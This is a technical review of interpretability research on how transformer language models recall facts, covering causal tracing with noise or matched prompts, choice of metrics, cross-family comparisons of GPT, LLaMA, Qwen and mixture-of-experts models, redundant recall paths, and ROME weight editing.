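Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model itself comes from testing GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, which uses sentences such as "Anna and Paul went home. Paul gave a book to". They corrupted the second "Paul", either with noise or by changing it to "Anna", which makes "Paul" the right answer. They then restored one attention head at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

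Head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0) normally helps with this task by attending from the second mention of a name to the first and signaling the repetition. Under noise, however, restoring its clean output seemed to make the right name less likely, which never happened with the swap. Zhang and Nanda point out that the head receives the noisy vector directly and that its usual attention pattern largely disappears. This does not fully explain the wrong sign, because the patch supplies the head's clean output. Perhaps later heads respond badly to a correct signal when the rest of the stream is noisy.

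They also looked at the three heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name on average. The swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. By itself this is weak evidence of a malfunction, since attending to both names might be reasonable when the model lacks information about which one was repeated.

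In the next, more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This fully recovered the logit difference between the two names after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean value), but recovered only 0.49 after noise. Noise had evidently damaged something else that the copying heads need. Zhang and Nanda still call their evidence tentative.

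The two methods can also identify different components. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", where the model should choose a later year, noise and swaps identified mostly different heads. Earlier, more detailed studies of the task had also found four of the heads identified with swaps. Swaps can still miss relevant heads. In the indirect-object task, both methods missed at least two of the three copying heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the name. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, most combinations of method and metric found all three.

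### Probability or logit difference

The choice of metric can reorder components even when the corruption stays the same. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, "Rome" 40% and all other words together 50%. Restoring each of three invented components has these effects:

| Component | Change in logits | Gain in probability of "Paris" | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
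| A | "Rome" −2 | 5 points | 2 |
| B | "Paris" +1.5 | 23 points | 1.5 |
| C | "Paris" and "Rome" +2 | 8 points | 0 |

Ranking the components by probability gives B, C, A, while ranking them by logit difference gives A, B, C. Component C raises the logits of both cities equally, so it does not help the model choose between them. It still scores well by probability because it raises "Paris" relative to words that are not cities.

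In GPT-2 XL, the metric affects where in the subject's name the FFNs seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the FFN effects over all layers and divided the result for the last token of the name by the result for the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under both kinds of corruption, the last token of the name looks more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens look more important than the last. The claim that FFNs recall facts mainly at the last token is therefore less certain than the original maps suggest, although blocking attention to that token, which involves no noise, also showed that it matters.

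Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that favour the wrong name in the indirect-object task. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head could be detected using probability, though both could still be detected using logit difference.

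Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for these reasons, but it has a weakness that is worst with swaps. After a swap, the model usually favours the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model will then lower that answer's logit and appear to help. Patching component A could be an example. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

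Some recent studies have adopted logit difference but still use noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traces facts in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their FFNs for each token. Noise does not supply a natural wrong answer, so the study takes one from CounterFact, such as "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, also uses logits rather than probabilities for patching, because a word's probability falls very quickly once it drops out of the top predictions.

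### Joint windows or single layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten FFNs at once because restoring a single one had almost no effect. An alternative is to restore each FFN separately and add up the effects, but this can rank layers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FFNs in layers 10 and 11 recover 3 points each alone and 5 together, while those in layers 20 and 21 recover 1 point each alone and 9 together. The first pair has the larger sum, 6 points to 2, even though the second pair recovers more when restored together, 9 points to 5.

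Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of FFNs together with summing the effects of restoring each FFN alone. They used GPT-2 XL, with noise and probability as in the original experiment. For windows of three, five and ten FFNs, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. Restoring single FFNs gave only a weak peak at layer 15. They suggest that a joint patch may stop corrupted information from flowing through the window, or that several layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone. They recommend trying single layers first and reading a window's score as a joint effect.

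The sums leave out interactions between layers. Kadu and colleagues examined pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the two outputs was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both at once. This supports using joint patching to detect cooperation, but a high window score doesn't show which layers cooperate unless the experimenter also has the scores of the separate layers.

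### Later tests of the advice

Li and Janson reran factual tracing on GPT-2 XL with a third kind of corruption. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant, which carries no information about the particular subject. They trained the constant so that restoring a component would recover as much of the answer as possible. The constant lowered the answer's average probability from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%.

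With the constant, restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best window under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Restoring attention in layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%, which makes wide windows less necessary. The training favours high scores, but that does not easily explain why the middle layers scored lower than under noise. Noise therefore seems to have made the peak for attention look lower and broader.

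Li and Janson also compared ways of removing components from GPT-2 small in the indirect-object task. They tested how closely five methods reproduced the ranking of components obtained with matched prompts. Replacing a component's output with a trained constant came closest (rank correlation 0.907), and setting it to zero was furthest off (0.590). For the median component, the trained constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did, so most of the damage from zeroing was not due to lost information. This is a reason for caution about experiments that set FFN outputs to zero, including the one by Geva and colleagues on enrichment. But Li and Janson note that good matched prompts are hard or impossible to construct for some tasks, and that the words the two prompts share may reveal useful information.

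Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a swap can miss important heads if the new prompt is too similar to the original. In the indirect-object task, exchanging the two names gave nearly the same ranking of heads whether they restored components or corrupted them (a rank correlation of 0.919). With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509. Despite its higher correlation, the exchange hides heads that detect the repeated name, because a name is still repeated afterward. One of these heads ranked second when they corrupted components using unrelated names, but fell outside the top 26 when they exchanged the names. Using several swaps that change different properties is therefore safer than using one.

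Even when the corrupted prompt is natural, patching can put the model in a state it would not normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking one coordinate from each can produce (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The researchers found such departures with three common methods of intervention. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

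Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can identify the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active during an intervention. Two common distance measures identified which successful interventions relied on these pathways with an AUROC of at most 0.62, and on one task they did worse than chance. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring for patching in these models, although the check can miss unusual combinations of normal values and the interventions did not include noise on the input.

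Direct comparisons since then suggest that noise often changes the strength of an effect more than its location. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or code fragments, in 6 of 10 test cases. Repeating the main measurements with neutral words did not change the structural conclusions. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compared noise with matched images, which *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) had proposed using, in three models that judge whether a scene is safe. Noise gave a weaker contrast, the opposite of the FFN result in GPT-2 XL. But where noise changed the verdict, the layers found with it were within two of those found with image pairs.

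Researchers still use noise to trace facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the original noise level and finds the familiar pattern in four models. Removing FFNs, as a separate check, again points to the early and middle layers at the subject's last token.

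## The same tests on seventeen models

The original tracing experiments all used GPT-style models, so it was unclear whether other families recall facts the same way. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention on 17 models. These were five models from the GPT family, three LLaMA models, five Qwen-2.5 models, and four that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and LLaMA models further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, they sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly. They did not separate exact recall from shortcuts and guesses. Saynova and colleagues had found that these produce different maps, so some of the differences between models could come from a different mix of prompts.

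### Restoring, severing and zeroing

All three tests focus on the last token of the subject's name. Choe and colleagues followed the noise-based procedure of Meng and colleagues for restoring and severing. Severing restores a clean state while holding a module at its corrupted output.

For the zeroing test, the researchers followed Geva and colleagues in setting the output of attention or of the FFN to zero, without adding noise, but did so in five consecutive layers instead of ten. They then computed the "objects rate", the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens for the subject that match words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

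Geva and colleagues required an exact match, while Choe and colleagues accept any token whose similarity to one of the Wikipedia words is at least 0.7 according to Sentence-BERT. This model turns text into vectors that are close together when their meanings are similar. The looser criterion gives credit for synonyms, but the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In their examples, "combat" and "fight" pass with 0.71, while "movie" and "cinema" fail with 0.68. Like the original measure, the objects rate reflects associations in general, not the particular fact a prompt asks for.

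### Results by family

For the severing test, Choe and colleagues chose the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all layers contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single layer contributes everything. The four models in their main comparison gave these results:

| Model | Stronger early module when restored | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing the FFN | Early module whose zeroing sharply lowers the objects rate |
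|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | FFN | 31.32% | 69.52% | FFN |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | FFN | 10.82% | 89.40% | FFN |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% | Attention |

In the two Qwen-based models, restoring and zeroing suggest that early attention matters a lot, while severing suggests that it hardly matters. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention. They also cite the high Gini coefficient of attention in Qwen, but this coefficient measures how unevenly an effect is spread across layers, and even a small effect can be concentrated in a few layers.

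The other 13 models mostly gave results similar to those of related models. Restoring early FFNs had the largest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention and early FFNs both contributed in the Qwen family as a whole. Severing early FFNs caused a large loss in every family, so Qwen seems to need both early modules. DeepSeek's Qwen-based models showed roughly the same pattern as Qwen, and its LLaMA-based model showed the same pattern as LLaMA, so the further training seems to have largely preserved each base model's pattern.

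There are several exceptions:

- In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention had a marked effect, unlike in the other GPT-2 models.
- In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring early attention had no clear effect, but zeroing it clearly lowered the objects rate.
- DeepSeek's 7B Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results under zeroing, which Choe and colleagues leave unexplained. In the 14B version, zeroing either module mattered.

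These results also count against the suggestion by Meng and colleagues that shallow models rely more on early attention. GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) showed no clear attention effect at the subject's last token, but GPT-2 Large (36 layers) showed one.

### Why severing and zeroing disagree

Choe and colleagues argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take other paths when one is blocked. An FFN works on each token separately, so severing it interrupts the flow of information directly. They therefore trust the zeroing test more.

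The numbers for GPT-2 XL do not fit this explanation well. With 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, it should have more alternative paths than any of the other three models in the table. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 336 heads, yet severing attention removed 31% of the effect in GPT-2 XL and only 8% in Qwen.

Another possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is the design of the severing test. The experimenter restores a clean state only at the last token of the subject, so the earlier tokens of the name are still noisy. If early attention gathers those tokens, its output is already damaged, and severing replaces it with another damaged output. A clean state restored after layer 5 also already contains everything attention wrote in earlier layers. The restoration test instead inserts an attention output that the model computed from the whole clean name, and the zeroing test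 removes such an output from a clean run. Attention that gathers the name would therefore score high when restored or zeroed and low when severed, as in Qwen. This doesn't explain the larger loss in GPT-2 XL. Restoring clean states at every token of the name before severing attention would test the idea.

The tests also use different measures, the probability of the right answer for severing and the number of words related to the subject for zeroing. A five-layer window covers 10% of the layers in GPT-2 XL, 18% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 31% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Zeroing can do damage that has little to do with lost information, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small.

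Methods can disagree just as much about an FFN. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first FFN of GPT-2 small ninth of 24 component groups for factual recall when it scores each group by the damage from zeroing it, but first when it scores them by swapping in outputs from another prompt. This FFN's output varies with the relation in the prompt, such as citizenship or occupation, so a swap can insert the wrong relation, while zeroing only removes the right one.

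### Storing a fact or assembling a name

A model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can recall much about the subject. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model cannot add facts about Seattle to "Space" before it has seen "Needle", because the name could still be "Space Jam". Only attention can bring "Space" to the position of "Needle". If zeroing attention prevents this, the later FFNs may fail to recognise the subject, and the objects rate would fall even if attention stored no facts.

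Early attention also gathers information within words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the second piece of a split word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to about 90%. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) tested whether the model uses what it gathers by splitting words that are normally one token, such as "poor" and "error", into two. It measured success by how closely the vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, matched the vector for the unsplit word. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or".

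When two words differed only in their first piece, copying the output of layer-1 attention from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap. When they shared the first piece and differed in the second, the same patch closed only 1%, and patching the layer-1 FFN closed 53%. Attention thus passed on the earlier piece, and the FFN combined it with the local one. Attention and the FFN played the same roles in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, none of which was a Qwen model. The method needs words that also exist as single tokens, so this experiment does not establish that names like "Space Needle" work the same way.

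Choe and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that early attention in Qwen only joins the tokens of a name by building 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Restoring early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distillation than in GPT-type models, and they conclude that the reliance on attention is intrinsic to these models. The result suggests that early attention in Qwen does more than join tokens, but it is weak evidence that attention stores facts. An attention head can attend to its own position, so its clean output may contain a copy of the subject that the noise has removed from the residual stream, and later FFNs could use this copy to recall the fact. Choe and colleagues ran only the restoration test on these prompts. Zeroing attention would have been more informative because it leaves the subject free of noise, so the effect could not come from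 attention restoring a clean copy.

In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts and also found that attention's effect peaked in about layers 1 to 5. They then edited the weights of both attention and FFNs, dividing the update according to each module's restoration effects summed over layers. Attention's share was 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 in Mistral-7B, so FFNs had the larger total effect even in Qwen.

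If Qwen stored unusually many facts in attention, editing attention as well as FFNs should help Qwen more than Mistral. On one standard set of facts, the joint method raised the success rate over MEMIT, a common method that edits only FFNs, by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points in Qwen and by 1.0 to 3.5 points in Mistral. Qwen had less room to improve, since MEMIT succeeded on more than 91% of its edits. Still, Liu and colleagues' results provide little support for the idea that Qwen needs a different editing method, and edits are poor evidence of where a fact was stored.

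### Tokenizers and architecture

Choe and colleagues also looked for design features that could explain the difference between families. One candidate was grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Five of the models they compared had these properties:

| Model | FFN hidden size | Attention heads | Grouped-query attention | Vocabulary size | Main site of early recall |
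|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | No | 50,257 | FFNs |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | Yes | 128,256 | FFNs |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Yes | 128,256 | FFNs |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Yes | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Yes | 152,064 | Attention |

FFN size and number of heads don't distinguish the Qwen models from the rest, and neither does grouped-query attention, which LLaMA also has. All the models use the same general type of tokenizer. Vocabulary size does distinguish the Qwen models, but Choe and colleagues doubt that it is the cause, because LLaMA's vocabulary is closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's. They suspect an interaction between several design choices and the training. Any feature that all the Qwen models share and the others lack, including the training data, would fit this table equally well.

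*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) nevertheless attributes a related difference to grouped-query attention. In each of three Qwen2.5 models, a single ablation was enough to cause 80% damage to factual accuracy. On the same facts, it took 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B, which has ordinary attention, and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Grouped-query attention may concentrate recall, but the LLaMA results suggest that it does not by itself move recall into early attention. The comparison covers only two families, which differ in many other ways.

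Position encoding could explain part of the contrast with GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, reassembled split words within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10 layers, and GPT-2 XL took 7. If names behave like split words, rotary models would assemble them in fewer layers, which would make attention's effect in those layers easier to detect. But LLaMA and Qwen both use rotary encoding, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

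### Later traces of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma

A 2026 replication found a smaller role for early attention in Qwen. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with noise, restoring ten layers at a time. Early-to-middle FFNs at the subject's last token were the main early site in both models. In Qwen, early attention also made a secondary contribution. This contribution persisted in Dream, a model that starts from Qwen's weights but is trained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

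The window size may explain part of the disagreement with Choe and colleagues. A ten-layer window covers more than a third of Qwen2.5-7B and adds up FFN effects from many layers. An attention effect confined to a few layers grows less as the window widens.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated both the restoration and severing tests of Meng and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B. The effects of severing FFNs and severing attention differed most in layers 3 to 10, and the study chose these layers for editing FFNs.

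The families also differ in the layer at which the subject begins to control the answer at the end of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this without adding noise, by copying the state at the last token from one natural prompt to another. Replacing the state for "capital of France" with that for "capital of Japan" should produce "Tokyo" if the state already determines the answer. These transfers began to work reliably at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, but at layer 18 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. In all three models, the relation began to control the answer at an earlier layer than the subject did, which agrees with the attention knockouts in GPT-2 XL. The patches replaced the whole residual stream, so they do not show which module causes the delay in Qwen. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 72B relies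 more on heads specific to one language than Llama 3.1 70B does when a question requires two linked facts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues traced two models in which a router chooses the FFNs, or experts, that process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8. For each model, the researchers used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert, then tested that selection on 128 other facts.

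In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right and a wrong answer by 0.901 on average. Restoring a single expert's contribution raised it by 0.463, while inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact changed it by −0.032. The expert therefore supplies something specific to each fact, though restoring it never made the right answer the top prediction. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the difference by 0.457. The selected expert raised it by only 0.099 and did worse than other active experts, but the pair the router chose did better on average than other pairs.

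Lu and colleagues restored experts only at the last token of the prompt and did not restore attention, so their results don't establish whether Qwen3 has the early attention effect seen in Qwen-2.5. Separating the two modules is also harder in these models, because attention influences which experts the router chooses. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model reduced the router's average probability for the top four experts by 54%. The mean reciprocal rank of the answer, which is 1 if the answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell by 29%. Restoring an attention output could therefore recover a fact by making the router choose the experts that help recall it.

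## More than one set of layers can recall the same fact

Tracing scores each module or window separately, so it cannot show which layers a model needs in combination. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, instead looked for sets of layers that must process the subject of a prompt before the model can answer correctly. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), all of which the model answers correctly with a single token.

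### Locking and isolating layers

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the right answer is "German". The vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" normally change from layer to layer. To find out when they have changed enough for the model to answer correctly, the researchers "lock" them, which means taking the vectors after some layer and feeding them into every higher layer at the same tokens, so that no later layer can change them. The other tokens go through all the layers as usual. Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the researchers can lock the name and still get "German".

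The "isolate" operation tests which layers up to that point the model needs. It uses a second prompt about a subject of the same type and length but with a different answer, here Bill Gates and "English". The experimenter picks a few layers as a candidate path. The lowest of them receives Merkel's original token embeddings, and each of the others receives the output of the previous layer on the path. Every skipped layer receives Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel.

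There are too many combinations of layers to test, so a greedy search skips as many layers as it can at each step. Feeding Merkel's embeddings straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding them into layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path. From there the search can skip to layer 8. It stops when the path reaches layer 9 or when locking the path's latest output already gives "German". Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path minimal because every layer on it is essential to that path, but a greedy search can miss a shorter path.

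They also ran the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had found with the lock. It could then jump past most of the early layers, and it usually found a different path that also worked. In these results, a path's length includes the embeddings as one step:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
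| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Recall therefore takes several layers in both models. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than LLaMA. Two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths skip no layers, and the average path skips only 0.7. Most of LLaMA's primary paths are the first few layers in order.

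### What the subject's vectors contain at the end of a path

An average end point of layer 4.6 means that the subject's vectors need no further processing after that layer, but they may not contain the answer. The layers at the last token of the prompt still run in full, and Yan and Jia found that late FFNs there promote the right answers in Llama-3-8B.

The vectors at the end of the path are necessary, since replacing them and everything above them with the other subject's vectors stopped the model from answering correctly for more than 99% of primary paths. But they are often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues fed them into all the higher layers and put the other subject's vectors in the lower ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens may also need information about the subject from the lower layers, or Gates's vectors there may steer the model towards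 "English".

A further test supports the first explanation. The researchers gave a layer on the path the wrong input but restored its correct output, which kept later tokens from reading the right subject at that layer. In 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, the answer depended on later tokens reading the subject correctly in at least one layer. The first layer was one of these layers in about 15% of all paths, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the model to compute specific attributes only later.

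### How far the alternative paths depend on the method

For 35.4% of the facts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, a path that joined the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative path also worked. Sometimes one layer in the primary path serves the same function as several in the alternative path, or the reverse. Since the greedy search looked for only two kinds of path, other paths probably exist.

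Gates's vectors in the skipped layers could distort the search, because later tokens get wrong information from them. To check this, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search with the latest vectors from the path in the skipped layers. The path lengths hardly changed (from 5.91 to 5.88 for LLaMA's primary paths), but the alternative paths ended deeper. Their average end layer moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in LLaMA and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. The number of layers needed to recall a fact seems fairly stable, while the depth of the alternative path depends on the intervention.

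These experiments patch whole layers and do not separate attention from FFNs, which is their main limitation as a test of the memory and routing hypothesis. A path that works under intervention may also play no part in a normal run, and Hochman and colleagues accept that the deeper paths could be remnants of training that the model never uses. They also did not separate recall from guesses based on names, and the model might guess "German" from "Merkel" alone.

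### Later layers that make up for a missing one

Some redundancy does take effect automatically when a component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they measured how much each attention and FFN output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced each output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

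The researchers expected that removing one layer's attention would lower the top answer's logit by at least that attention's direct contribution, because later layers would also lose part of their input. In most layers, the logit fell by less. Attention in a later layer often contributed more than before, which they called the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late FFNs, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. With invented numbers, suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "German". After its removal, a later attention layer adds 0.8 more than before and the late FFNs subtract 0.6 less, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

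Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, would be an obvious explanation, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

A knockout can also have no effect for two opposite reasons. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, the output is

y = x + f

where x is what a component contributes and f is what later components add in response. If f is always −x, the later components erase the contribution, and removing x changes nothing because x never affected the output. But if f is 0 while x is intact and takes over its value when it is missing, removing x again changes nothing, even though x normally supplies the whole answer.

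Partial erasure is common in newer models even without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averages about −0.2, which means that if the two output vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Both attention and FFNs contribute to this correction. It grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer also weakens the correction that follows it.

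GPT-2 does not show this pattern, which may be another reason to be careful about applying module scores from GPT-2 XL to Llama or Qwen. However, Patrawala and colleagues did not study how the correction affects such scores.

### How a useful module can score near zero

A useful module can score near zero in a knockout because other modules take over its role. It can also score near zero when an experimenter restores it in a corrupted run. If recall takes five layers in sequence, for example, one clean output cannot make up for the damage in the other four. This may be why restoring a single FFN in GPT-2 XL had almost no effect. A module can therefore score near zero in both tests even if it normally contributes to recall.

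Redundancy can also raise scores. If either of two modules is enough to recover the answer, their two restoration scores together can exceed 1.

### Writing a new fact into one FFN

Activations only show what carries a fact during a run, so Meng and colleagues tested where facts are stored by changing weights. Tracing had pointed to the middle-layer FFNs at the end of the subject's name, so they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing a single matrix in one of these FFNs.

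The matrix W turns the FFN's internal activations into its output. ROME treats it as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. It computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging the FFN's internal activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value v\*, an FFN output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
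3. It changes the matrix so that the key k\* returns the value v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, and the formula keeps these changes as small as possible across the keys in the sample. The change to the weight matrix has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row.

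Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits in GPT-2 XL, each giving one subject a false attribute and each tested separately. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not change, the old answer was still more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every original prompt, but it kept the old answer more likely for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. ROME generalised best to paraphrases when it edited layer 18 at the last token of the subject, close to the FFN peak in the tracing results.

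ROME's success shows that the rest of the model responds to a suitable vector at that point. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle FFNs store facts. But ROME chooses v\* to produce "Paris" without finding out where "Seattle" came from, so the edit could succeed even if the old fact were stored somewhere else. The edits also work in only one direction, so the experimenter has to make a separate edit to change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

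### Tracing scores and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact and found almost no relationship. In GPT-J, restoration scores alone explained 1.6% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked. The correlation was −0.13 within layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers.

Their best-known figure is that the choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation, but most of that variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer they tested. This leaves little for tracing scores to explain. Success on paraphrases is a fairer test because it varied more within each layer. The main conclusion holds on that test too, since adding the restoration score to the choice of layer raised the share of variation explained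 only from 27.9% to 30.3%.

Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing. They used four editing methods to insert false facts, erase or strengthen true ones, and make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, as in tracing. The restoration score added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained, and that gain came from the task with noisy prompts. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, it added 0.2 points to the prediction of ROME's success. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and scores from zeroing FFN outputs.

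### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that their result arises because an edit at one layer can override a fact that comes from another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle FFN could store any fact equally well, in which case edits should succeed at many layers. The results of Hase and colleagues are therefore compatible with FFNs acting as memories.

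*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can work without changing the stored fact. Suppose an FFN's internal activation is (1, 0) for a landmark in Paris and (−1, 0) for one in Rome. The first coordinate has no effect on the FFN's output. The second could make the model answer "Paris", but it is normally 0 for both landmarks. Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch uses the difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which does. The paper also shows that patches along a single direction correspond approximately to rank-one edits of the weights. An edit like ROME's can therefore succeed whether or not the FFN stores the fact.

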